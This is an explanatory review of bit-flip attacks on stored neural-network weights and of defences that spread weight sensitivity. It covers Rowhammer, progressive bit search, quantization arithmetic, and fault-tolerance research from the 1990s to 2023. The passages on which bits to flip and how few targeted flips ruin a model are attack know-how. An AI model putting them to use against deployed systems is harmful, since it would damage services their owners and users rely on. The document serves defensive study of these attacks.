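# Spreading weight sensitivity across a neural network as a defence against bit-flip attacks

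## Stored weights, bit flips and the measurement of sensitivity

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends almost entirely on stored numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets their values, and the computer then stores them in memory as bits and reads them whenever it runs the model. Radiation or a low supply voltage can cause a bit flip, which turns a stored 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. An attacker can sometimes cause bit flips on purpose. The best-known technique is Rowhammer, in which a program repeatedly accesses some rows of a memory chip until susceptible cells in neighbouring rows lose their charge. A bit-flip attack uses such faults to damage or steer a deployed model.

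Most bit flips have no noticeable effect, but a few can ruin a model with millions or billions of weights, because its output depends far more strongly on some weights than on others. One family of defences is designed to even out that dependence, so that no single flip does much harm and an attacker has to make a great many. Judging such a defence requires a measure of how much harm a given flip does, and the usual measure can be derived with a little arithmetic.

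### A linear layer and its loss

Most of the weights in a modern language model sit in linear layers. A linear layer takes a list of input numbers and computes each output by multiplying every input by a weight and adding up the products, so y = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ. Each output has its own weights, and Y = XW is shorthand for all the outputs together. The numbers that pass between layers are called activations. Each position in the input list is a channel, and a channel whose values are far larger than the others' is an activation outlier.

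The loss is a single number that measures how badly the model predicts on a set of examples. Its gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. If the gradient for a weight is 2, raising that weight by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.002. Training uses the gradient to adjust the weights so that the loss falls, but an attacker who can compute the gradient can use it to find changes that raise the loss.

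### How a computer stores a weight

Many deployed models use quantization, storing weights as small integers, often of 8 bits, with a shared scale. *LEAN* (Rahaman and Bhunia, 2026) sets each layer's scale to the layer's largest weight magnitude divided by 127 and stores every weight as the nearest whole number of scale units. The eight bits encode that integer in two's complement, the usual format for signed integers. The lower seven bits count for 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and the top bit, the sign bit, counts for −128.

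In a layer with a scale of 0.004, a weight stored as the integer 5 has the value 5 × 0.004 = 0.02 and the bits 00000101. If the sign bit flips, the bits become 10000101, the integer becomes 5 − 128 = −123, and the weight becomes −0.492. The flip step is the distance the weight moves, here 0.512. If the lowest bit flips instead, the integer becomes 4 and the flip step is 0.004.

The flip step depends on which bit flips and on the scale, but not on the weight's own value. Flipping the sign bit moves any weight in this layer by 0.512, slightly more than the largest weight the layer can contain (127 × 0.004 = 0.508). Because the largest weight sets the scale, one unusually large weight increases the flip step of every other weight in its layer.

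Models that aren't quantized store their weights in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. The common 32-bit format has one bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the mantissa, which holds the digits. Flips in the mantissa are mostly harmless. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which one changes 0.15625 to 0.15625828. A flip in the exponent can change a weight far more. The weight 0.02 is 1.28 × 2⁻⁶, and flipping its highest exponent bit produces 1.28 × 2¹²², or about 7 × 10³⁶. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (Pranto, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which 0.002 becomes 6.8 × 10³⁵.

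The effect of flipping an exponent bit depends on the direction of the flip. *TrainSDC* (2026), a study of faults during training, derives the rule for a 16-bit format with the same exponent field. With the exponent bits numbered from zero, flipping bit j multiplies the value by 2 to the power 2ʲ if the bit was 0, and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. For the top bit, number 7, the factor is 2¹²⁸. Trained weights are nearly always smaller than 2 in magnitude, and any number that small has a 0 in the top exponent bit, so flipping that bit almost always enlarges the weight. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026) note in *From Arithmetic to Logic* that errors in integers are additive and bounded, while errors in a floating-point exponent are multiplicative.

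Quantization does not fully remove the multiplicative kind, because the shared scale is usually a floating-point number, and a flip there rescales every weight that uses it. Random faults rarely hit the scale. In a layer with a million 8-bit weights and one 32-bit scale, the chance that a random flip lands in the scale is about four in a million. Quantized models also keep some other small groups of values, such as biases and normalization weights, at high precision. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, flipped single random bits in ResNet-18, a small image classifier. The median loss of accuracy was 75 percentage points for flips in the high-precision values and zero for flips in the quantized weights.

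In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) flip only the 8-bit weights of linear layers. They leave out scales, normalization values and word embeddings (the table that turns words into numbers), so their results apply to the linear weights, not to the whole model.

### Gradient times flip step

Suppose a flip moves a weight by the step Δ. If the loss were a straight line in that weight, it would change by the gradient times Δ. Rahaman and Bhunia take the size of this product as the sensitivity of a stored weight:

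sensitivity = |∂L/∂w| × Δ

where ∂L/∂w is the gradient of the loss L with respect to the weight w. For the sign flip worked above, a gradient of 0.01 gives a sensitivity of about 0.005, and a gradient of 2 gives about 1. Within one layer the steps are equal, so the gradient alone decides which sign bits matter most. Between layers the scale counts too. The weights at the top of this ranking form the sensitive tail; in one ResNet-18 the top 1% of weights held about a fifth of the total.

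In a linear layer it is possible to see where part of a large gradient comes from. An output is a sum of products, and changing one weight by Δw leaves all the other products alone. The output therefore changes by exactly

Δy = x × Δw

where x is the activation that the weight multiplies. This is no approximation, and it holds for steps of any size. With the step of −0.512 from the worked example, an activation of 0.1 shifts the output by −0.0512 and an activation of 10 shifts it by −5.12. The same fault in the same kind of weight does a hundred times as much damage to the output because of the number it happens to multiply. Liu and Chen accordingly score a channel by its largest activation over a set of ordinary text.

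Nazari, Makrani and colleagues (2024), in *Forget and Rewire*, arrive at the same factor from the gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient for a weight is the activation it multiplies, times the gradient of the loss with respect to the output it feeds. For a single input the sensitivity then splits into three parts:

sensitivity = |x| × |∂L/∂y| × Δ

A defence can shrink the activation that meets a given weight, make later layers less sensitive to a disturbed output, or shorten the flip step. A large disturbance at one layer's output need not cause a large error at the end of the network, since later layers may damp it. Liu and Chen explicitly call their relation local.

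Rahaman and Bhunia tested whether the product of gradient and step identifies the most sensitive weights by flipping real sign bits one at a time in a ResNet-18. Flips in the 1,000 weights with the highest estimates raised the loss by 0.0069 each on average, while flips in 1,000 randomly chosen weights caused no measurable change. The estimate therefore works for ranking weights in an ordinarily trained model, but these averages do not show how accurately it predicts the actual damage.

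### Where the estimate goes wrong

A gradient describes how the loss responds to small changes in the current weights, but flipping a sign bit makes a large change. In the worked example, the weight jumps from near zero to almost the most negative value the layer can hold. Flipping each bit and measuring the loss would capture the effect of such jumps, but *ScaleBITS* (2026), a paper on choosing how many bits each part of a model needs, calls an exact calculation for every weight computationally infeasible. Hong and colleagues estimated that a complete scan of one image model with 138 million weights would take about 942 days on their cluster.

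The next best thing is to add the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast the gradient itself changes:

change in loss ≈ gΔ + ½hΔ²

Here g is the gradient and h the curvature along that weight. A weight with a gradient of zero and a curvature of 2 has no first-order sensitivity, yet a step of 0.512 would raise the loss by about 0.26. This case can plausibly occur because training ends roughly where the average gradient is zero. Some methods therefore keep only the curvature term, while others keep only the gradient term. *ScaleBITS* favours the gradient term, provided it is measured on the quantized model. Rounding moves the weights off the optimum, which makes the gradient term dominate, and estimates from the unrounded model failed to give a meaningful ranking.

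*Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (Xu, 2026) explains how a weight's average gradient can be zero even when individual predictions are sensitive to that weight. A language model computes a loss for every token (a word or piece of a word). If a weight has a gradient of +3 on one token and −3 on another, the average is zero, although changing the weight affects both predictions. Averaging the squared gradients instead gives 9. Under a standard approximation, the curvature term equals half the mean squared first-order change in loss per token, so the two repairs are closely related.

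Curvature is a local property, however, and may not predict the effect of large changes in a weight. Pranto and colleagues tested HERO, a training method designed to make networks robust to small, bounded weight changes, on a digit classifier with 21,840 floating-point weights. They counted the weights in which flipping a single bit could reduce accuracy by more than a tenth. There were 10,544 such weights after ordinary training and 10,274 after HERO. Training for robustness to small changes therefore gave little protection against bit flips, which is a reason to prefer tests with real flips to any calculated score.

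A list of single-weight sensitivities also omits how simultaneous flips interact, since their effects on the loss do not simply add up. If two weights feed the same output and each multiplies an activation of 2, changes of +0.512 and −0.512 cancel exactly. If both weights move by 0.512 in the same direction, the output shifts twice as far as it would from one flip, and the loss may rise by much more than twice as much.

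Finally, both gradients and activations are computed from particular inputs. A weight that matters only for medical text will look unimportant if measured on encyclopedia articles. Rahaman and Bhunia found a version of this problem in attacks that make a model classify images of one class as another. On two of their image models, the weights that mattered for a single class ranked only modestly on data from all classes, and a defence built on the general ranking did not slow the attack.

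### Random and targeted flips

In tests with random faults, each stored bit flips independently with a set probability, called the bit error rate. Even at a rate of 3 in 10,000, Liu and Chen flipped about 859,000 bits per trial in a language model with half a billion parameters. Treating flips as independent is a simplification. Bacellar and colleagues point out that real hardware also produces stuck cells, bursts of errors and failures of whole memory lines, and that formulas based on independent flips can understate the danger of these faults.

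A targeted attack chooses which bits to flip. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, compared targeted and random flips on an 8-bit ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Flipping 13 chosen bits, out of 93 million, lowered it from about 70% to 0.1%, the accuracy of random guessing. Earlier studies had mostly examined how a network performs on average as errors accumulate. Hong and colleagues observed that an attacker wants the worst damage from the fewest changes, and good average performance doesn't protect against that.

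The method behind the thirteen flips, progressive bit search, has become the standard test attack. It uses gradients on a small batch of inputs to find promising bits, measures the loss with candidate bits flipped, commits the most damaging flip, and repeats the process on the damaged model. Recomputing after each flip catches some of the interactions described above, but the search is greedy and never goes back to look for a better combination. The number of flips it needs is therefore an upper limit on what an attacker needs, and a better search might manage with fewer. The same qualification applies to every claim that a defence "requires" a certain number of flips.

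### What the attacker knows

An attacker's knowledge of a model is separate from their control over which bits flip. Hong and colleagues distinguish a surgical attacker, who can flip an intended bit, from a blind one, who cannot tell where a flip will land and so gains little from knowing the model. Most tests of defences assume surgical control, which favours the attacker because only some memory cells can flip at all. According to Abumandour and colleagues, search-based attacks typically also assume that the attacker knows the exact weights and has a batch of test data, and that the weights stay fixed after the search.

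The terms for levels of knowledge vary from paper to paper:

| What the attacker has | Nazari and colleagues | Liu and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| No knowledge of the model; flips fall at random | – | black-box |
| An undefended copy of the model, but no gradients from the defended one | basic | – |
| The defended model's weights and gradients, but not the defence's settings | expert | gray-box |
| All of that and the settings of the defence | oracle | white-box |

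The meaning of "white-box" varies between papers. Rakin and colleagues, whose attack came before the defences discussed here, used it to mean access to the weights and gradients, while Liu and Chen also include the complete configuration of the defence. A defence-aware attacker, who knows the defence and its settings as well as the model, is the hardest test. This test matters most for defences that work partly by concealment, because they may fail once their settings are known.

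### How the tests report damage

Clean accuracy is the defended model's accuracy when no bits have been flipped. A defence that lowers it makes the model worse for users even when there is no attack. For language models, the usual equivalent is perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better.

The flip budget is the number of flips needed to push a model past a stated level of damage, so it depends on the level chosen. Rakin and colleagues counted flips until the accuracy of a ten-class image model fell below 11%, where guessing would give about 10%. Nazari and colleagues use a loss of more than 10% of accuracy, and Liu and Chen use a perplexity above 100. Flip budgets from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, but the ratio between the budgets of a defended and an undefended model in the same test is informative. Some papers state damage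 as a relative accuracy drop, which is the lost accuracy divided by the original accuracy, so a fall from 95% to 85.5% is a relative drop of 10%.

For random faults, the tests measure the failure rate (the share of trials in which the damage passes the threshold) and the worst case (the greatest damage in any trial). The worst case tends to grow as researchers run more trials, so it means little without the number of trials. That number also matters when the failure rate is zero. If 1,000 independent trials produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

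### Spreading sensitivity and the alternatives

Other defences deal with the faults and leave the sensitivities unchanged. Detection methods check for signs of tampering. NeuroPots, as Nazari and colleagues describe it, uses certain non-critical weights as bait, checks them for changes and restores the originals. Correction methods store extra information that hardware or software can use to rebuild damaged values. The simplest form, which *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) considers, keeps several copies of every sign bit and takes a majority vote. Error-correcting codes need less memory, but covering every weight bit still takes 12 to 20% of the model's memory, according to Rahaman and Bhunia, so some schemes cover only the most sensitive weights. Hiding methods try to keep the attacker from finding those weights. *ObfusBFA* (2025) inserts randomized dummy operations,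 which are meant to turn targeted flips into random ones.

Spreading sensitivity reduces the damage a bit flip can do, but doesn't prevent the flip or correct it in memory. It cannot make a model immune, and Nazari and colleagues say they aim to raise the number of flips an attack takes, not to rule attacks out. Spreading combines well with error correction, since a model with fewer highly sensitive weights needs an error-correcting code to protect fewer of them.

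The benefit of spreading sensitivity depends on the kind of fault. For example, suppose two linear-layer outputs each have 100 inputs and the scale of 0.004 used above. Output A has one input of 10 and 99 inputs of zero, while every input to output B is 1. An attacker can shift A by 5.12 by flipping one sign bit, but needs ten flips in the same direction to shift B as far, because each flip shifts B by only 0.512. The largest sensitivity matters most against a targeted attack, because the attacker starts with the most sensitive weight.

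For random flips, Bacellar and colleagues derive the expected squared error of an output. Each of the eight bits flips with probability p and contributes the square of its step, and these contributions add up over all the inputs. With 8-bit weights, an intact scale s and a low error rate, the result is approximately

expected squared error ≈ p × 21,845 × s² × (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)

The number 21,845 is the sum of the squared steps of the eight bits in integer units, and the sign bit accounts for three quarters of it. The sum in brackets runs over every input, so the whole distribution matters here. That sum is 100 for both outputs (10² for A and 100 × 1² for B), so spreading gives no advantage by this measure.

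However, the two outputs do not fail equally often. Suppose the model breaks when an output shifts by more than 3. A single sign flip in the weight on A's one active input is enough to break A, while B can tolerate any five flips. At low error rates, B is therefore much safer than A, even though their expected errors are identical. At high error rates, dozens of B's weights are wrong at once, so the small shifts can add up past the threshold too, and then only a smaller total would help.

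## Fault tolerance by spreading work over neurons, from the 1990s to 2019

Research on spreading a network's work across its neurons began as a way to tolerate hardware failures, long before bit-flip attacks. Around 1990, engineers were designing analog chips in which every neuron and connection was a physical component that could fail. A neuron, or unit, adds up its weighted inputs as a linear layer does, then passes the sum through an activation function, whose output in those networks was usually between 0 and 1. Hidden units sit between the inputs and the outputs. A 4-10-3 network has 4 inputs, 10 hidden units and 3 outputs.

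### Spare units that did not help

*Limits to the fault-tolerance of a feedforward neural network with learning*, an early study of character recognition, concluded that fault tolerance appears only if the training method produces it. Many researchers had assumed that such networks would tolerate faults automatically because they had more units than their tasks required. Kerlirzin and Vallet (1993) showed in *Robustness in Multilayer Perceptrons* that backpropagation, the standard gradient-based training method, does not give a network the best possible resistance to the loss of neurons.

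In *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks*, Mehrotra, Mohan and Ranka (1994) examined what spare hidden units do. They trained networks of several sizes to identify which quarter of a square contains a point, a task that needs two hidden units, and then disturbed the trained weights. The average damage fell as the number of hidden units rose from two to four and barely changed after that, but the worst damage did not fall. The extra units lowered the average only because a random fault was more likely to hit a unit that did nothing.

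Sensitivity was just as unevenly distributed in a 4-10-3 network that sorted iris flowers into three species. Two of its ten hidden units accounted for 57% of the total sensitivity, measured from faults in each unit's connections, and the five least sensitive units together accounted for about 3%.

### Limiting the harm from each loss

One remedy is to make fault tolerance a condition of training. Neti, Schneider and Young (1992), in *Maximally fault tolerant neural networks*, took this approach while modelling how the auditory system locates sounds. In symbols, such training looks for weights that minimize the error E while satisfying

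Eⱼ − E ≤ δ for every hidden unit j

where Eⱼ is the error with unit j removed and δ is the largest increase the designer will accept. This turns training into a large constrained optimization problem. Neti and colleagues found solutions to it for their sound-localization task, and these classified new examples better than networks from ordinary backpropagation did.

Because the condition applies to every unit, it limits the damage from losing any single unit, whereas the average could hide one critical unit among many idle ones. It does not limit the damage from losing two units at once. Suppose a decision requires a total above 0.5 and two units each contribute 0.6. The network can lose either unit without harm, but the decision fails if both are lost. Checking the condition also takes an extra evaluation of the network for every hidden unit, which is practical with a few dozen units but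 requires a great deal of computation with millions.

### Copying units and scaling down their weights

A designer can also spread the work after training. Suppose a hidden unit outputs 0.8 and feeds the next layer through a weight of 0.4, so that it contributes 0.32. The designer can add a second unit with the same incoming weights and give each copy an outgoing weight of 0.2. The total contribution is still 0.32, but losing one copy removes only 0.16 of it. With four copies, each with an outgoing weight of 0.1, losing one would remove 0.08.

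Mehrotra and colleagues built a procedure around this step. It removes every hidden unit whose sensitivity is below a tenth of the highest, retrains the network, copies the most sensitive unit with halved outgoing weights, and repeats. Removing idle units makes room for useful copies; Forget and Rewire later did something comparable with idle connections. On the iris task, the procedure cut the ten hidden units to four, built the network up to nine, removed two more and ended at ten again. The original ten-unit network was only about as robust to large disturbances as a six-unit network from the procedure, and it was less robust to small ones than any of the rebuilt networks. Penalizing large weights during training also helped, but much less.

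They also proved that copying lowers the network's sensitivity when the most sensitive connection is between the hidden units and the output, provided the network is well trained and the disturbances worsen its performance. The result depends on their defining a fault as a percentage change in a weight, so that halving the weight also halves the fault.

Copying a unit and halving its outgoing weights does not by itself reduce the error from a bit flip in one of those quantized weights. With an activation of 0.8, the sign flip from the earlier example, which changes the weight by 0.512, shifts the next layer's input by about 0.41 whether the weight is 0.4 or 0.2. Copying reduces this error only if the layer's largest weight shrinks, which allows a smaller quantization scale. Copying does reduce the effect of flips in the incoming weights. If such a flip lowers one unit's output by 0.5, the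 next layer's input falls by 0.2 in the original network and by 0.1 in the copied one.

Some hardware faults can cause larger errors than the complete loss of a unit. Clay and Sequin (1991), in *Limiting fault-induced output errors in ANNs*, examined units whose output sticks at one of the chip's supply voltages. If a unit that should output 0.1 sticks at 1, the error through a weight of 0.4 is 0.36, nine times the 0.04 error from losing the unit completely. They addressed this by using many more hidden units and capping the contribution of each.

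In *Complete and Partial Fault Tolerance of Feedforward Neural Nets*, Phatak and Koren (1995) also built fault-tolerant networks by copying hidden units. They showed that less than threefold redundancy cannot protect a network against every possible single fault. The first round of copying brought the largest improvement in partial fault tolerance.

### Training with faults and noise

Training can also encourage a network to spread its work without anyone choosing which units to copy. Judd and Munro's *Nets with Unreliable Hidden Nodes Learn Error-Correcting Codes* made hidden units misfire at random during training by reversing the sign of their output. The task was to pass one of eight symbols through 30 hidden units and recover it at the output. Judd and Munro trained four networks, with misfire probabilities of 0, 5, 10 and 30%, and tested each over a range of fault rates. Networks trained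 with more misfires withstood faults better.

The explanation lies in the hidden layer, where each symbol produces a pattern of outputs. A fault does harm when it makes one symbol's pattern look like another's. In 16-30-16 networks, the distance between patterns, averaged over 100 random starts, grew with the misfire probability until that probability approached one half. Training had in effect produced an error-correcting code, in which every symbol involves many units and no single unit determines the answer. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, later became common for other reasons.

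Murray and Edwards, in *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory*, disturbed the weights instead. At each step they changed every weight by a random percentage of its value, up to 40% in either direction at the highest setting, and reduced the noise to 1% as training converged. Their analysis explains why this evens out the dependence on individual weights. If the noise has mean zero and variance σ², and e is the error in an output o without noise, then near the end of training

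expected squared error ≈ e² + σ² × [(w₁ ∂o/∂w₁)² + (w₂ ∂o/∂w₂)² + …]

The full expansion has another term, which involves curvature, but it is multiplied by e and fades as the error shrinks. Each bracketed term is the squared effect of a proportional change in one weight. Because the effects are squared, the same total effect gives a larger sum when it is concentrated in fewer weights. If one weight has an effect of 1 and another has none, the sum is 1, whereas if both have an effect of 0.5, the sum is 0.5. Training that minimizes the noisy error therefore favours spreading the effects evenly.

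Murray and Edwards tested the prediction on two tasks, recognizing letters drawn on a 5-by-5 grid and deciding whether a 16-by-16 patch of a photograph showed an eye. They trained 35 sets of weights at each of five noise levels and then removed up to a quarter of the connections at random. On both tasks, the networks trained with noise lost accuracy more slowly. Noise also raised accuracy on new photographs, from 67.9% without noise to 75.4% at the 40% noise level.

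Later work added the penalty directly to the training objective, without using noise. Edwards and Murray (1998), in *Towards Optimally Distributed Computation*, constrained the relative importance of the weights so that computation would spread "thinly and evenly" through the network, and tested this on one artificial and one real-world task. Bernier, Ortega and colleagues (2000), in *Obtaining Fault Tolerant Multilayer Perceptrons Using an Explicit Regularization*, penalised the expected increase in mean squared error when the weights deviate. This increase depends on the network's mean squared sensitivity, the average of squared effects like those in the formula above. *A Quantitative Study of Fault Tolerance, Noise Immunity, and Generalization Ability* uses such measures to predict how much a trained network will degrade, so that a designer can choose the network predicted to degrade least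 from several that perform equally well.

A network with a low mean squared sensitivity can still depend heavily on one weight. A single effect of 3 adds 9 to the sum of squares, while a hundred effects of 0.4 add 16, so the penalty is lower for the network with the critical weight. *A learning algorithm for fault tolerant feedforward neural networks*, by Nait-Charif and Ito, instead targets the largest sensitivity. In each training cycle, the method estimates how much the output error depends on each weight and shrinks the weight with the highest estimate.

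These methods also prepare a network for faults much smaller than many bit flips. Noise of 40% moves a weight of 0.02 by at most 0.008, whereas the sign flip described earlier moves it by 0.512, or 64 times as far. Removing a connection with a small weight is also a small change. Because the noise is proportional to the weight, a weight near zero adds almost nothing to the noise penalty even if its gradient is large, but flipping its sign bit could do serious damage.

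### How many failures a network can bear

None of these experiments established how many failures a given network could survive. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, proved a bound that holds for any training method and without retraining after a failure. The simplest version applies to a network with one hidden layer and one output. It assumes that the intact network is within ε′ of the correct answer on every input, and that an error of up to ε is acceptable. A failed neuron "crashes", meaning its output becomes 0.

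Each hidden neuron outputs at most 1, so losing it changes the result by no more than its outgoing weight. If w_max is the largest of these weights in magnitude, losing n neurons changes the result by at most n × w_max. The network therefore stays within the accepted error whenever

n ≤ (ε − ε′) / w_max

With an accepted error of 0.10, an intact error of 0.04 and a largest weight of 0.02, the network can lose any three neurons. The bound requires slack between ε′ and ε, which comes from having more neurons than the task needs. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui call the bound tight because equality can occur when the lost neurons all have the largest weight and outputs near 1, on an input where the existing error is in the same direction as the error caused by the loss. A particular network may never receive such an input, and can then tolerate more losses than the bound guarantees.

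Copying every neuron and halving the outgoing weights reduces w_max to 0.01, which by the formula raises the number of lost neurons the network is guaranteed to tolerate from three to six. An attacker who could disable neurons would then need to disable more of them to exceed that number. Copying gives no such advantage against random failures, because a chip with twice as many neurons will also have about twice as many failures, and the guaranteed fraction stays the same. *The Faulty Behavior of Feedforward Neural Networks with Hard-Limiting Activation Function* reports that larger networks tolerated the same percentage of faulty connections less well.

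In networks with several layers, an error can grow on its way to the output. At each later layer, the bound multiplies the error by the number of working neurons, the largest weight and the steepest slope of the activation function. For a layer of 100 neurons with a largest weight of 0.5 and the standard sigmoid activation, whose steepest slope is 0.25, the factor is 12.5. Two such layers give a factor of about 156. Real errors rarely grow this fast because they partly cancel, so the bound greatly overestimates them in deep networks.

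A less conservative guarantee is possible if failures are random. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, bounded the output error when each neuron or weight crashes with a small probability. Their proof assumes that neighbouring neurons in a layer behave similarly, so the neurons that still work resemble those that crashed. Training with a penalty derived from the bound can make a given design more fault-tolerant.

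### When an adversary chooses the fault

Guarantees based on random faults assume that a fault is no more likely to strike an important component than an unimportant one. That assumption fails when an adversary chooses the fault. Judd and Munro describe a code in which six hidden units form two groups of three, and each group stores one bit in triplicate. One misfire in each group is harmless, because the two correct units outvote the faulty one. Two misfires in the same group reverse the vote and change the message. Of the 15 ways to choose two units from six, 6 put both in the same group, so two random misfires cause an error 40% of the time. An adversary who knows the groups can cause an error every time.

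The 2017 crash bound covers every possible choice of lost neurons, including the most important ones, so it does not have this weakness. However, it assumes that a failed neuron stops sending values, whereas a flipped weight usually makes a neuron send a wrong value. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui proved that no network can tolerate even one faulty neuron if that neuron can send arbitrarily large values. A flip in the top exponent bit of a floating-point weight comes close to this case. An activation function that never exceeds 1 would limit the damage in a hidden layer, but many current networks use functions with no upper limit.

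The guarantee covers neurons that send wrong values only if the size of those values is limited. Quantization limits the error from each flipped weight, provided the scale and the activations stay within bounds. However, the multilayer guarantee multiplies that error by a worst-case factor at every later layer, so in a deep network the resulting bound can exceed any useful tolerance after a single flip.

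## Guided bit-flip attacks and the first hardened networks, 2019 to 2023

In 2019, two groups directly measured how fragile trained networks are, which worst-case bounds were too loose to show. Hong and colleagues flipped single bits in floating-point image classifiers, while Rakin and colleagues searched quantized classifiers for the most damaging combinations of flips.

### Single flips in floating-point networks

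Hong and colleagues tested 19 networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour pictures in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and photographs in a thousand classes (ImageNet). In the eight MNIST networks they flipped every bit of every weight, one at a time. In the larger networks they flipped only exponent bits, and in the ImageNet networks only the top exponent bit of 20,000 randomly sampled weights. They called a weight vulnerable if flipping one of its bits could cause a relative accuracy drop of more than 10%.

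In 18 of the networks, between 40 and 51% of the weights were vulnerable. Most networks also had at least one bit whose flip alone could make the model collapse. Flips in the top exponent bit were the main cause of damage. Hong and colleagues compared flip directions in five networks and found that every harmful flip turned a 0 into a 1, as expected from the arithmetic of exponents.

Positive weights were vulnerable more often than negative ones because most of these networks use ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU therefore erases a huge negative output before it reaches the next layer. When Hong and colleagues gave one digit-recognition network an activation function that lets negative values through, the share of vulnerable weights rose from 50% to 99%.

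Doubling the width of a digit-recognition network's layers left the share of vulnerable weights almost the same (50.0% against 50.2%), so a random flip was about as likely to do damage. Dropout lowered the share by at most 6.3 percentage points. A flip that raises one weight to 10³⁶ overwhelms the contributions of all the other units, however evenly the computation is spread across them, so spreading can help only once something limits the size of a single error.

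Capping activations can limit the damage from a bit flip. Hong and colleagues trained a digit network with ReLU6, which caps ReLU's output at 6, and the share of vulnerable weights fell from 50.2% to 1.4% with no loss of accuracy. Substituting ReLU6 into AlexNet after it had been trained on ImageNet cut the share from 47% to 3%, but also cut accuracy from 56.5% to 39.8%. Capping each layer at the largest activation seen on ordinary images preserved accuracy and left 5% of the weights vulnerable.

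Quantization also limits the error a bit flip can cause. When Hong and colleagues stored the weights of LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, as 8-bit integers, the share of vulnerable weights fell from 49% to zero, while accuracy fell only from 99.24% to 99.03%.

Even untargeted bit flips could damage floating-point networks. Hong and colleagues estimated that one random flip had at least a 1.3% chance of seriously damaging VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million weights. They then simulated Rowhammer attacks on 12 memory chips, using records of where each chip's bits flip. The simulated attacker could not choose which bits of the running program changed, yet an average of 15.6 of every 25 runs damaged the model.

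### Thirteen flips in a quantized network

After quantization, no single bit flip could ruin LeNet-5, but a few flips together can still ruin a quantized network. Rakin and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 that had lost almost no accuracy to quantization (69.8% in floating point, 69.5% with 8-bit weights). A median of 13 chosen flips over five trials reduced its accuracy to 0.1%, while 100 random flips reduced it by only about 0.6 percentage points. Per flip, the chosen ones did roughly 900 times as much damage. Breaking the floating-point version required no search, because flipping the top exponent bit of one random weight was enough.

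Larger networks were no safer. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 have about twice as many weight bits as ResNet-18, yet each failed after 11 flips. AlexNet, with 489 million bits, failed after 17. Storing the weights in 4 or 6 bits instead of 8 made no consistent difference on CIFAR-10.

The damage from bit flips depends partly on which layer they hit. In a version of VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, 20 flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to 10%, while 20 flips in the last layer left it at 85%. Rakin and colleagues attribute the difference to later layers multiplying an early disturbance. They add that the pattern may not hold for every network design. In ResNets, where shortcut connections carry values past some layers, the search spread its flips more evenly.

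They also tried a defence modelled on adversarial training, a standard way to harden networks against manipulated inputs. For each batch of training images, they trained the network to perform well both intact and with one damaging bit flipped. This did not make it more robust. They argue that some of the network's 93 million bits will always remain vulnerable, however many the training has covered. Later defences therefore changed the distribution of the weights or the way the network stores and uses them.

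### Binary and clustered weights

According to *ZeBRA* (2021), progressive bit search tends to flip top bits and turn small weights into large ones, for example from 0 to −128 in integer units. To counter this, *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack* (He, Rakin and colleagues, 2020) proposed two ways to train a network without small weights.

Binarization-aware training allows each weight only two values, +s and −s, where s is a scale that a group of weights shares. Each weight then needs only one bit of storage. Training keeps a precise copy of the weights for its small updates but computes predictions from their signs, so the network learns to work with two values.

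With binary storage, a flip turns +s into −s or the reverse, changing the weight by 2s. The advantage over 8-bit storage is that s usually depends on the average weight magnitude in the layer, not the largest. Suppose a layer's weights average 0.05 in magnitude but the largest is 0.508. Flipping a sign bit changes any weight by 0.512 with 8-bit storage, but by 0.1 with binary storage. One unusually large weight can no longer make the change much bigger for all the others.

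Piecewise clustering is a milder version that keeps the 8-bit format. It adds a penalty to the training loss that pulls each layer's positive weights towards one value and its negative weights towards another. The distribution of the layer's weights changes from a single peak around zero to two peaks, one on each side. A coefficient sets the penalty's strength, so the designer can trade accuracy against clustering.

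The absence of small weights does not fully explain why clustering helps. Flipping the sign bit of an 8-bit weight moves it by 128 units whatever its value, so 0 becomes −128 and 50 becomes −78. Clustering reduces the change in the actual weight only if it also shrinks the layer's largest weight, which sets the scale. If the weights gather near ±0.1 and the largest magnitude is 0.127, the scale is 0.001 and a sign flip changes a weight by 0.128.

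Both methods mainly reduce how much a bit flip changes a weight. They also make the weights, but not the activations, more equal in size. In a layer with binary weights, flipping a weight that multiplies an activation of 10 still shifts the output a hundred times as far as flipping one that multiplies 0.1. Flipping the most sensitive weights in such a layer does less damage than before, but those weights can still stand out from the rest just as much.

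### Sharing an error among neighbouring weights

Li and colleagues took a different approach in 2020 with weight reconstruction, which rebuilds the weights from the stored values when the model runs. *Aegis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as spreading a change in a few weights over many.

Diffusion can reduce how much a bit flip in a sensitive weight changes the output. In an idealized group of eight weights, one multiplies an activation of 10 and the other seven each multiply an activation of 1. Without diffusion, a sign flip that moves the first weight by 0.512 shifts the output by 5.12. If the reconstruction spreads the change evenly, each weight moves by 0.064 and the output shifts by 0.064 × (10 + 7), or about 1.09.

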